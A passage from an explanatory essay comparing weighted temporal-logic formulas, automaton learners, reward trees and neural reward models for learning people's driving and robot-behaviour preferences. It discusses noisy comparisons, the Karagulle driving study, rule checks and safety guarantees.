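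The validation questions also gave limited information about each person. A perfect result, which occurred in 57% of cases, required only three correct predictions. Every question included the highest-ranked trajectory, so the test showed whether the person liked that trajectory, but not whether the formula ranked the others correctly. Karagulle and colleagues expected people who replayed trajectories more often to be less consistent, but found no clear relationship. One participant who asked for five replays in the pedestrian scenario still had 100% agreement in both sets of questions.

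### How one wrong answer can spoil an automaton

Rahmani and Fu's merging algorithm treats every answer as correct and has no noise parameter, so a single false answer can change the result for many words.

The 22-answer sample for the garden has only one strict preference between "tulips only" and "worst". If the owner accidentally reverses it, no cycle appears, and the algorithm learns the order "best", "mixed", "worst", "tulips only", with the bee's tulips-only trips last.

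This order contradicts her answer that mixed and tulips only cannot be compared, but the algorithm ignores the contradiction. More data could also expose the mistake. If she also says, correctly, that some other tulips-only trip is better than a worst one, each of the two ranks has to be above the other. No preference automaton fits this cycle, and the algorithm has no way to decide which answer to drop.

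A false tie can do more harm. If she says that "tulip" and "tulip, daisy" are equally good, the algorithm merges all the words ranked "tulips only" with all those ranked "best". Her correct statement that "best" is better than "tulips only" then compares the merged group with itself, so it has no effect on the order. Even a hundred correct strict answers between the two original groups would not undo the merge.

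With a 10% error rate, the chance that all 22 answers are right is about 10%. Asking every question three times and taking the majority would raise it to 54% but require 66 questions. Asking five times would raise it to 83% and require 110. Randomly chosen words require 9,950 answers, and even with one error per thousand, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 21,000.

Other exact learners have the same weakness. One false answer can make Shah and colleagues' method permanently eliminate the correct specification. It can also leave the constraint solver in Hsiung and colleagues' REMAP with no solution.

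### Borrowing from methods for noisy labels

No version of these automaton learners seems to tolerate noisy comparisons, and Rahmani and Fu don't include one in their plans for future work. Methods for other kinds of noisy data could be a starting point. For example, Gaglione and colleagues, whom Rahmani and Fu cite, learn temporal logic formulas from noisy data with MaxSAT, a technique that satisfies as many constraints as possible when it can't satisfy them all.

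Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, deal with robots whose sensors sometimes miss an event or report one that didn't happen. Their method, PROB-IRM, uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each event is, given the sensor's reading and its known error rates. It then gives each noisy example a penalty and looks for the reward machine with the lowest total of

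length of the machine's description + penalties for the examples it fails to explain.

In simulated grid worlds, robots trained with the learned reward machines performed about as well as those trained with handcrafted ones. But PROB-IRM assumes that it is always known whether the robot has completed the task. It also handles uncertainty about what happened, whereas the uncertainty in learning from comparisons is usually about the person's judgement.

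The same idea could work for comparisons if the learner added a penalty for each answer that a candidate specification contradicts. With a 10% error rate, a natural penalty is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The learner could then reject a mistaken answer of "tie" when accepting it would contradict several strict preferences.

### When people make the same error every time

Repeating questions and adding up evidence work only if errors are reasonably independent. If one misunderstanding led the customer to choose more clearance all three times, the odds of 81 to 1 would greatly overstate the evidence. Asking her again would probably produce the same answers and raise the odds further.

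Research on reward models has found that people's judgments differ systematically from the usual assumption that they compare the total reward earned within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates this with two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. The first ends just before the car crashes badly into the wall. In the second, the car starts in danger but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

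The paper proposes that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible from the same starting point. If transitions are deterministic, this is

regret = value of the start − (reward within the clip + value of the end),

where the value of a state is the total future reward under the best possible behaviour. Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 100. The escape begins where a scrape is unavoidable, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The other clip begins safely and ends with an unavoidable crash, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The regret model predicts that people will choose the escape. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) also concludes that regret describes real human preferences better than the total reward within a clip.

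Other explanations rely less on the best possible behaviour. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a clip's score is the reward within it plus a value for its last state. That value may reflect what the person believes will happen next, so two people with the same goals could answer differently because one trusts the car's brakes more. *SP3O* (2026) assumes that viewers predict the future from the system's current behaviour.

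A temporal logic score has the same problem if the recording ends too early. Under "always stay clear of the wall", the clip that ends before the crash has positive robustness, while the clip with the scrape violates the rule. A person who chooses the scrape seems to prefer breaking the rule, when she is trying to avoid a worse violation. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal this, and the sign check would misdiagnose it.

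Showing complete trajectories would help. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), regret and total reward predict the same preferences when transitions are deterministic and both clips start in the same state and run until the task is over. In the stop sign example, this means showing every approach from the same starting position and speed until the car stops.

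Viewing conditions can also cause systematic errors. The simulator study's pedestrian formula included limits on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The racing drivers felt both when they recorded the trajectories, but the participants judged the trajectories with the simulator's motion system switched off. Someone who dislikes hard braking in a real car might not notice it on a screen, so her answers could be consistent and still misrepresent her preferences.

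## What does the logic add to a learned reward model, and what does it cost?

One could fit an ordinary reward model, instead of a weighted formula, to a rider's answers. In their 2023 driving study, Karagulle and colleagues tried both on the same people's answers.

### The driving study

Karagulle and colleagues studied two scenarios, one with a car approaching a stop sign and one with a car approaching a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing. In the crosswalk scenario, the car must keep below a speed limit and stay behind the crosswalk until the pedestrian has gone. For each scenario, they simulated 100 lawful trajectories and made 50 pairs from them, each with differences large enough for people to notice. Eight people aged 25 to 35 judged the pairs. They answered the stop-sign questions twice, which measured their consistency.

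Each model then had to predict answers that it had not seen. Karagulle and colleagues split each person's fifty answers at random into 35 for training and 15 for testing, and did this ten times. They fitted the formula's weights by random sampling and by gradient descent, and compared them with two standard models:

- a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of features;
- a support vector machine, which takes the difference between two trajectories' features and classifies it as "first preferred" or "second preferred".

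The features for both standard models were the signal's content in five frequency bands and its ordinary robustness. The table shows average accuracy over all people and splits.

| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Pedestrian, training | Pedestrian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, sampled weights | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Formula, gradient descent | 80.2% | 72.4% | not run | not run |
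| Bradley–Terry | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Gradient descent was too slow for the pedestrian formula. It also had the lowest stop-sign result in the table, even though Karagulle and colleagues reported the best of eleven starts.

The sampled weights did about as well as the standard models. At the stop sign, they beat Bradley–Terry by 1.3 percentage points, or one extra correct prediction in every five test sets of 15 pairs. Eight people together gave only 400 answers per scenario, excluding repeats, so an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about 2 points before allowing for differences between people. The lead of 2.7 points over the support vector machine in the pedestrian scenario is more suggestive, but it is still only two extra correct predictions in every five test sets.

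Inconsistent answers probably limited all the methods at the stop sign, since Karagulle and colleagues found that every method predicted less accurately for people who answered less consistently. They did not repeat the pedestrian questions, so it is unclear whether accuracy was higher there because people were surer of their answers or because the models suited the task better.

The features may also have limited the standard models' performance. Frequency bands describe how quickly a signal changes, but if they record only its strength in each band, as is common, they lose information about when a change happens. Features such as the distance at which braking starts and the hardest deceleration would make it easier to model a rider who likes early braking. The study did not test such features or a neural network.

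### The safety test

For one participant, Karagulle and colleagues also tested whether the models would rank a lawful stop above an unlawful one, using a hundred mixed pairs with one stop of each kind. First they trained the models on the fifty pairs of lawful stops that the participant had judged, and tested them on the hundred mixed pairs. Then they added fifty of the mixed pairs to the training data and tested on the other fifty. The table shows how often each model preferred the lawful stop.

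| Training data | Formula, sampled weights | Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful pairs only | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| Lawful and mixed pairs | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The formula was certain to score 100%, because positive weights never change the sign of robustness, so the experiment could only have caught a programming error. The same effect appears in training, where the sampled weights made four errors on the fifty lawful pairs (92% correct) and four on the hundred pairs in the larger set (96% correct). The mixed pairs were ordered correctly whatever the weights were, so they gave the method no information for choosing weights.

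The other two columns are empirical, and in the first row both models did worse than chance. Karagulle and colleagues do not explain why, but a model trained only on lawful stops can easily learn to score unlawful ones higher. Suppose a rider likes to stop close to the sign. A linear model might learn to score a stop as minus its distance from the sign, so that stopping 1 metre short scores −1 and 4 metres short scores −4. This fits her answers perfectly. But a car that overshoots by 2 metres has a distance of −2, so it scores +2, which is higher than any lawful stop.

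Mixed pairs correct most of this error, but they can be hard to collect. Karagulle and colleagues note that recording real violations of a safety rule is often infeasible and that simulated ones may be unrealistic. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) offers one way to get them. People compare clips generated by a learned model of the environment, so no one has to carry out the dangerous behaviour, and they can give several safety reasons for each choice. Even with mixed pairs, a perfect score on fifty test pairs does not guarantee that the next pair will be ranked correctly.

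### A reward model with a rule check

The engineer has already written the traffic rule as a formula, so a reward model can use it too. If u is any learned score, define

u*(s) = u(s) if s satisfies the rule, and −∞ if it does not.

With this check, every lawful stop outranks every unlawful one. Unlawful stops all tie, but the engineer can rank them by ordinary robustness. Both standard models would have scored 100% in each row of the safety test. Their accuracy in the main study would not have changed, because all the pairs there were lawful. The fair comparison is therefore on accuracy, where the formula's lead was small.

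This division of labour is older than preference learning with weighted formulas. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) first compute a permissive strategy, which includes many, and possibly all, of the ways a robot can satisfy a temporal logic rule however its surroundings behave. The robot then learns to maximise an initially unknown reward using only actions that this strategy permits. The resulting behaviour always satisfies the rule, and for some rules it is also provably optimal, but for others a different strategy might earn more reward.

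Their approach also covers a case that ranking finished trajectories does not. Before a car enters a crosswalk, it has to check whether it could still obey the rule if a pedestrian stepped out. A robustness score computed on the completed trajectory comes too late to change the car's action.

Other methods enforce rules less strictly. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes *shielding*, which blocks unsafe actions before the robot takes them, from methods that penalize violations during training. The paper's own method uses penalties, which give the learning algorithm more frequent feedback. But a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas a shield prevents the unsafe action as long as its model of the surroundings is right.

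### From ranking trajectories to driving a car

Karagulle and colleagues have a reply to the rule check. They argue that it is unclear how to use a generic preference model in control design, whereas their learned formula can both rank existing trajectories and help to generate new ones. In this second use, a solver chooses the control inputs that

maximise r(s, w) subject to the car's equations of motion,

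where w is now a fixed set of learned weights. If any possible trajectory has positive robustness, the best one also has a positive weighted score, and so it satisfies the rule. With known weights and linear equations of motion, this is a mixed-integer linear program.

In 2024, the same group tried this on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian. The formula required the car to stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian and reach a goal area, with loose limits on acceleration and jerk. When the solver only maximised the weighted score, the car slowed down or steered towards the edge of its lane to move further from the pedestrian. This was odd driving, but it satisfied the formula, which had no condition on the car's position in the lane.

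They corrected this with recorded human driving. The solver now had to

minimise (difference from the recorded drive) − λ r(s, w), subject to r(s, w) > 0,

where λ sets how much the rider's preferences count against the recording. If the recorded drive broke the rule, the new one still obeyed it. In a pilot study with four people, however, three preferred their own recorded drive to the generated one because it seemed smoother. The solver had used a simplified, linear model of the car, and the simulated car could not follow its plan exactly, which made the ride jerkier.

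The same mismatch weakens the guarantee, because the solver proves only that the planned trajectory obeys the rule. If the real car can stray half a metre from the plan, the plan needs at least that much clearance to spare. The condition r > 0 doesn't ensure this, so an engineer would have to require a minimum for the unweighted margin as well.

This second program also weakens the reply. Its safety comes from the constraint r > 0, and the learned weights don't affect which trajectories satisfy that constraint. The preferences affect only the objective, where another score could replace them. For example, a linear reward for low speed near the crosswalk would fit into the same program with the same guarantee. A neural network is harder to include because, if it consists of piecewise-linear units, it may need a 0–1 variable for each one. That is feasible for a small network but not for one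 with billions of parameters.

The reply is therefore strongest against large neural reward models and weak against simple linear ones. Engineers use neural reward models to control robots, usually through reinforcement learning, but this training doesn't produce a proof that the resulting behaviour obeys a rule.

### Memory of past events

Most preference-based reinforcement learning, including recent methods such as *PrefO2O* (2026), still assigns a reward to each moment and adds the rewards up. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that most methods closely follow Christiano and colleagues' formulation and add techniques to reduce the number of comparisons needed or train the robot better. The network that calculates each reward is usually *Markovian*, meaning it receives only the current state and action. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*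 (2026) calls this the standard architecture.

Such a sum can't represent the tile robot's dryer rule if the state is just the colour of the current tile. Compare two trips:

- water, dryer, charger;
- dryer, water, charger.

The first trip obeys the rule and the second breaks it. Both visit the same three tiles, so their total rewards are equal whatever reward each tile has. No number of comparisons can fix this. An automaton separates the trips because it ends the first in state "dry" and the second in state "failed".

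A reward model can have memory too. The engineer can add "wet or dry" to the state, as a reward machine does, but this requires knowing in advance what the robot has to remember. Alternatively, the reward model can be a network that takes the history as input, such as the transformer that *MAPL* (2026) trains on comparisons by people or AI models to score robot locomotion. The network then has to learn which past events matter, and nobody can be certain that it has found the right ones.

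Large video models can also miss brief events. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that can compare two robot videos using eight frames from each. In a 40-second video, that is one frame about every six seconds, so a gripper that touches a hot surface for half a second may not appear at all. When the model scores a single video as it unfolds, its input always includes the current frame, so the touch would be included when it happened but might not be a few seconds later. Under a rule that the gripper must always avoid hot surfaces, that half-second would make the whole trajectory fail, provided the robot has a sensor that records the touch.

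### Few parameters, or few answers

A weighted formula is much smaller than a neural network. Liang and colleagues started with a vision-language model of about four billion parameters and trained it on more than a million trajectories, while the driving study fitted each person's weights to 35 answers.

The formula can have many more weights than a simple reward model. In the driving study, the Bradley–Terry model had six weights, one for each feature, while the formula had a separate weight for every instant covered by each "always" and "eventually". The formula's structure keeps the number of answers low by ruling out most rankings in advance. An engineer can also fix some weights and learn only the rest.

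The formula's structure can exclude the ranking a person wants. Increasing a margin never lowers the weighted score, so a formula whose only condition on distance is "do not pass the sign" can't reward stopping closer to it, other things being equal. A linear reward model can easily represent a rider's preference for stopping right at the sign, but this formula can't. An engineer could add the condition "stop within 50 metres of the sign", whose margin grows as the car gets closer. But the engineer would have to anticipate the preference before asking the rider about it, and choose a limit loose enough that no lawful stop violates it.

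The number of answers needed also depends on what the model already contains. Liang and colleagues need no new human comparisons, because they generate theirs automatically. They pair a successful attempt with a failed one, a video of the requested task with one of a different task, or a video with a version that runs partly backwards. Their model's rank correlation on trajectories was on average 14% higher than that of earlier reward models, and robots that used it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative in each application. It needs only a video and an instruction, with no hand-written conditions. But it learns from these comparisons only whether a robot is completing its task, not whether a particular rider prefers to brake early.

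### Which part is readable?

*Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey of learning from rewards, calls the interpretability of reward models an open challenge, since most of them produce a score without a reason that people can check. Karagulle and colleagues present their formulas as an interpretable alternative. The rule in each formula is easier to inspect than a network, at least for someone trained to read temporal logic, but an engineer wrote it. The method learns the weights, which are much harder to read.

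In their later simulator study, Karagulle and colleagues acknowledged that the size of a weight isn't easy to interpret, since a larger weight can make a condition either more or less decisive, but they consider the order of the weighted scores interpretable. It would be clearer to tell a rider which condition and moment determined the score, for example, "this stop ranked lower because of how close the car was to the sign at second 9".

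Reward trees make the learned part readable. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, learn a decision tree that sorts each moment of a trajectory by simple tests such as "is the altitude below 50?". Every leaf of the tree has one reward. They build the tree in four stages:

1. Use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a total score for each whole trajectory.
2. Spread each total evenly over the trajectory's time steps, and set a leaf's reward to the average over all the steps that fall in it.
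3. Add whichever test most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, and repeat.
4. Remove tests that contribute too little.

For example, suppose flights A and B each last ten steps and have totals of −10 and −40, or −1 and −4 per step. A never drops below an altitude of 50, while B spends five steps below it. The low leaf contains only steps from B, so its average reward is −4. The high leaf contains ten steps at −1 and five at −4, so its average is −2. The tree then gives A a total of −20 and B −30, so it still ranks A above B.

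Bewley and colleagues tested this on three simulated flying tasks, with 1,000 comparisons answered by a program. The table shows the median drop in performance over ten runs when the agent used the learned reward instead of the true one. Zero means no loss, and 1 means the agent did as badly as random behaviour.

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 |
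| Chase another aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The trees did slightly worse, but they had only about 20 leaves. Both kinds of model tolerated error rates of up to about 20% without a noticeable drop in performance. One tree for the chase task, with 17 leaves, contained the exact altitude limit of 50 that the true reward used. The low reward below that limit could also be traced to particular answers. In a simplified version of the tree, 49 comparisons paired a flight that had gone below the limit with one that had visited the neighbouring leaf, and the program always preferred the flight that stayed above the limit.

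The same tree missed the ideal following distance of 20, since the lowest distance it tested for was 43.3, and it included some features that the true reward didn't use. Much of the tree's value is that an engineer can see these faults. But a readable rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, and the agent still went below the altitude limit in 8 of 500 flights.

A tree can learn a limit from comparisons because its reward jumps there. The limit therefore marks where the person's preference changes sharply, which may not be where behaviour becomes unacceptable. Each test applies to a single step, so a tree has no more memory than a Markovian network. A tree learns readable conditions that an expert would have to supply for a weighted formula, but it lacks the formula's temporal operators and its guarantee.

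More recent work looks for readable structure inside neural networks. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) scores text through concepts people understand, such as helpfulness and correctness. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people why they preferred a trajectory and trains the network to predict the reason along with the reward. Because the network outputs the reason separately, even a sensible reason may not be what produced the reward.

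### One bad moment against a hundred good ones

In the usual weighted score, a single condition at a single instant determines the result. Suppose a delivery robot must always keep clear of people. On trip P, it has 5 metres to spare for 99 seconds and 1 metre for one second. On trip Q, it has 1.1 metres to spare for all 100 seconds. With equal weights, P scores 1 and Q scores 1.1, so Q ranks higher. Many people would choose P, as would a reward model that added up the metres for each second, which would give P 496 and Q 110.

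Weighting the instants doesn't solve this in general. If P's close moment comes at second 40, a large weight on second 40 can give P the higher score, but that weight doesn't help a similar trip whose close moment comes at second 60.

The score also leaves a controller free to do almost anything outside the worst moment. Once that moment is as good as possible, swerving at other times doesn't lower the score unless another weighted margin falls below the one at that moment. A term that keeps the car close to recorded driving, like the one in the 2024 controller, removes much of this freedom.

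A robustness score can take into account more than the worst moment. Mehdipour and colleagues show that weights can be added to all the known robustness scores that follow the structure of a formula, and some of these use averages. Such a score could favour P, and its sign would still show whether a trajectory satisfies the rule. However, the exact learning method and the mixed-integer controller would need a new encoding, because both rely on minimums and maximums.

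Adding up rewards works for journey time, energy use or general smoothness, where people accept a loss at one moment for a gain at another, but not for a rule against collisions.

### A guarantee no better than the formula

The guarantee holds only for the rule as written and the signals as measured. The crosswalk formula in the driving study begins with "if a pedestrian is present". If the car's detector misses the pedestrian, that condition is false and the formula is satisfied at any speed. Dangerous drives then count as compliant, and the choice among them depends on the rider's preferences. A hard rule check added to a reward model would fail in the same way.

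An expert also has to write the rule. Karagulle and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method and hope that language models will eventually translate plain descriptions into formulas. Some requirements are hard to express as a formula at all. People can easily see that a robot has folded a towel badly, but would struggle to list measurable conditions for a good fold.

Learning the safety rule from comparisons would remove the need for an expert but create other problems. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, study rules of the form "the average total cost must stay below a limit", where the cost function and the limit are both unknown. They find that the Bradley–Terry model tends to underestimate the average because it learns the order of the costs but not their size. Real safety costs often include a few very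 large ones, since one collision can lead to several more.

Suppose nine trajectories have a true cost of 1 and a tenth has a true cost of 91. Their average cost is 10, which exceeds a limit of 5. A learned model that gives the tenth a cost of 11 and the others their true cost ranks all ten correctly and puts the bad one above the limit. But the average under this model is only 2, so the robot's behaviour appears safe.

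Li and colleagues therefore collect a safe-or-unsafe label for each trajectory as well as the comparisons. In training, they push the cost of unsafe trajectories above the limit by an extra amount δ. They prove that adding δ produces more high costs than training without it. The proof doesn't show that the costs become accurate, so a δ that is too large could make the robot needlessly cautious. Even a perfect limit on the average cost allows some individual runs to go badly, while a temporal logic rule applies to every run.

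### Choosing between them

A weighted formula is the better choice when an expert can state the rule, sensors can measure its conditions, and the person's preferences are mostly about how much margin to leave and when. It is especially useful if the person will answer only a few dozen questions and the controller already plans with a mixed-integer solver. Stopping at signs and passing pedestrians nearly fit this description, although the formula would need an extra condition for the rider who likes to stop right at the sign.

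If nobody can write the conditions down, a reward model is the only realistic option of the two. This is the case for most household manipulation, where a robot works from video and success is easier to recognise than to define. The robot should also have independent limits on speed, force and workspace, because the reward model's score offers no protection against behaviour unlike its training data.

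Many tasks combine a rule that is easy to write with preferences that have little to do with it. In driving, the law concerns speed and distance, while a passenger may care about smoothness, journey time and the view. For such tasks, a reward model subject to a hard temporal logic constraint is likely to work better than a weighted formula, because the engineer doesn't have to express every preference as another requirement. If the designer or a regulator wants to inspect what the system has learned about the passenger, the reward model can be a small linear model or a reward tree.

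The driving study doesn't show how much more or less accurate a weighted formula is than this combination when both have well-chosen features, but its data could help answer that. All its trajectories are lawful, so a researcher could refit the reward models with features for braking distance, deceleration and stopping position, and compare them with the formula on the same splits.
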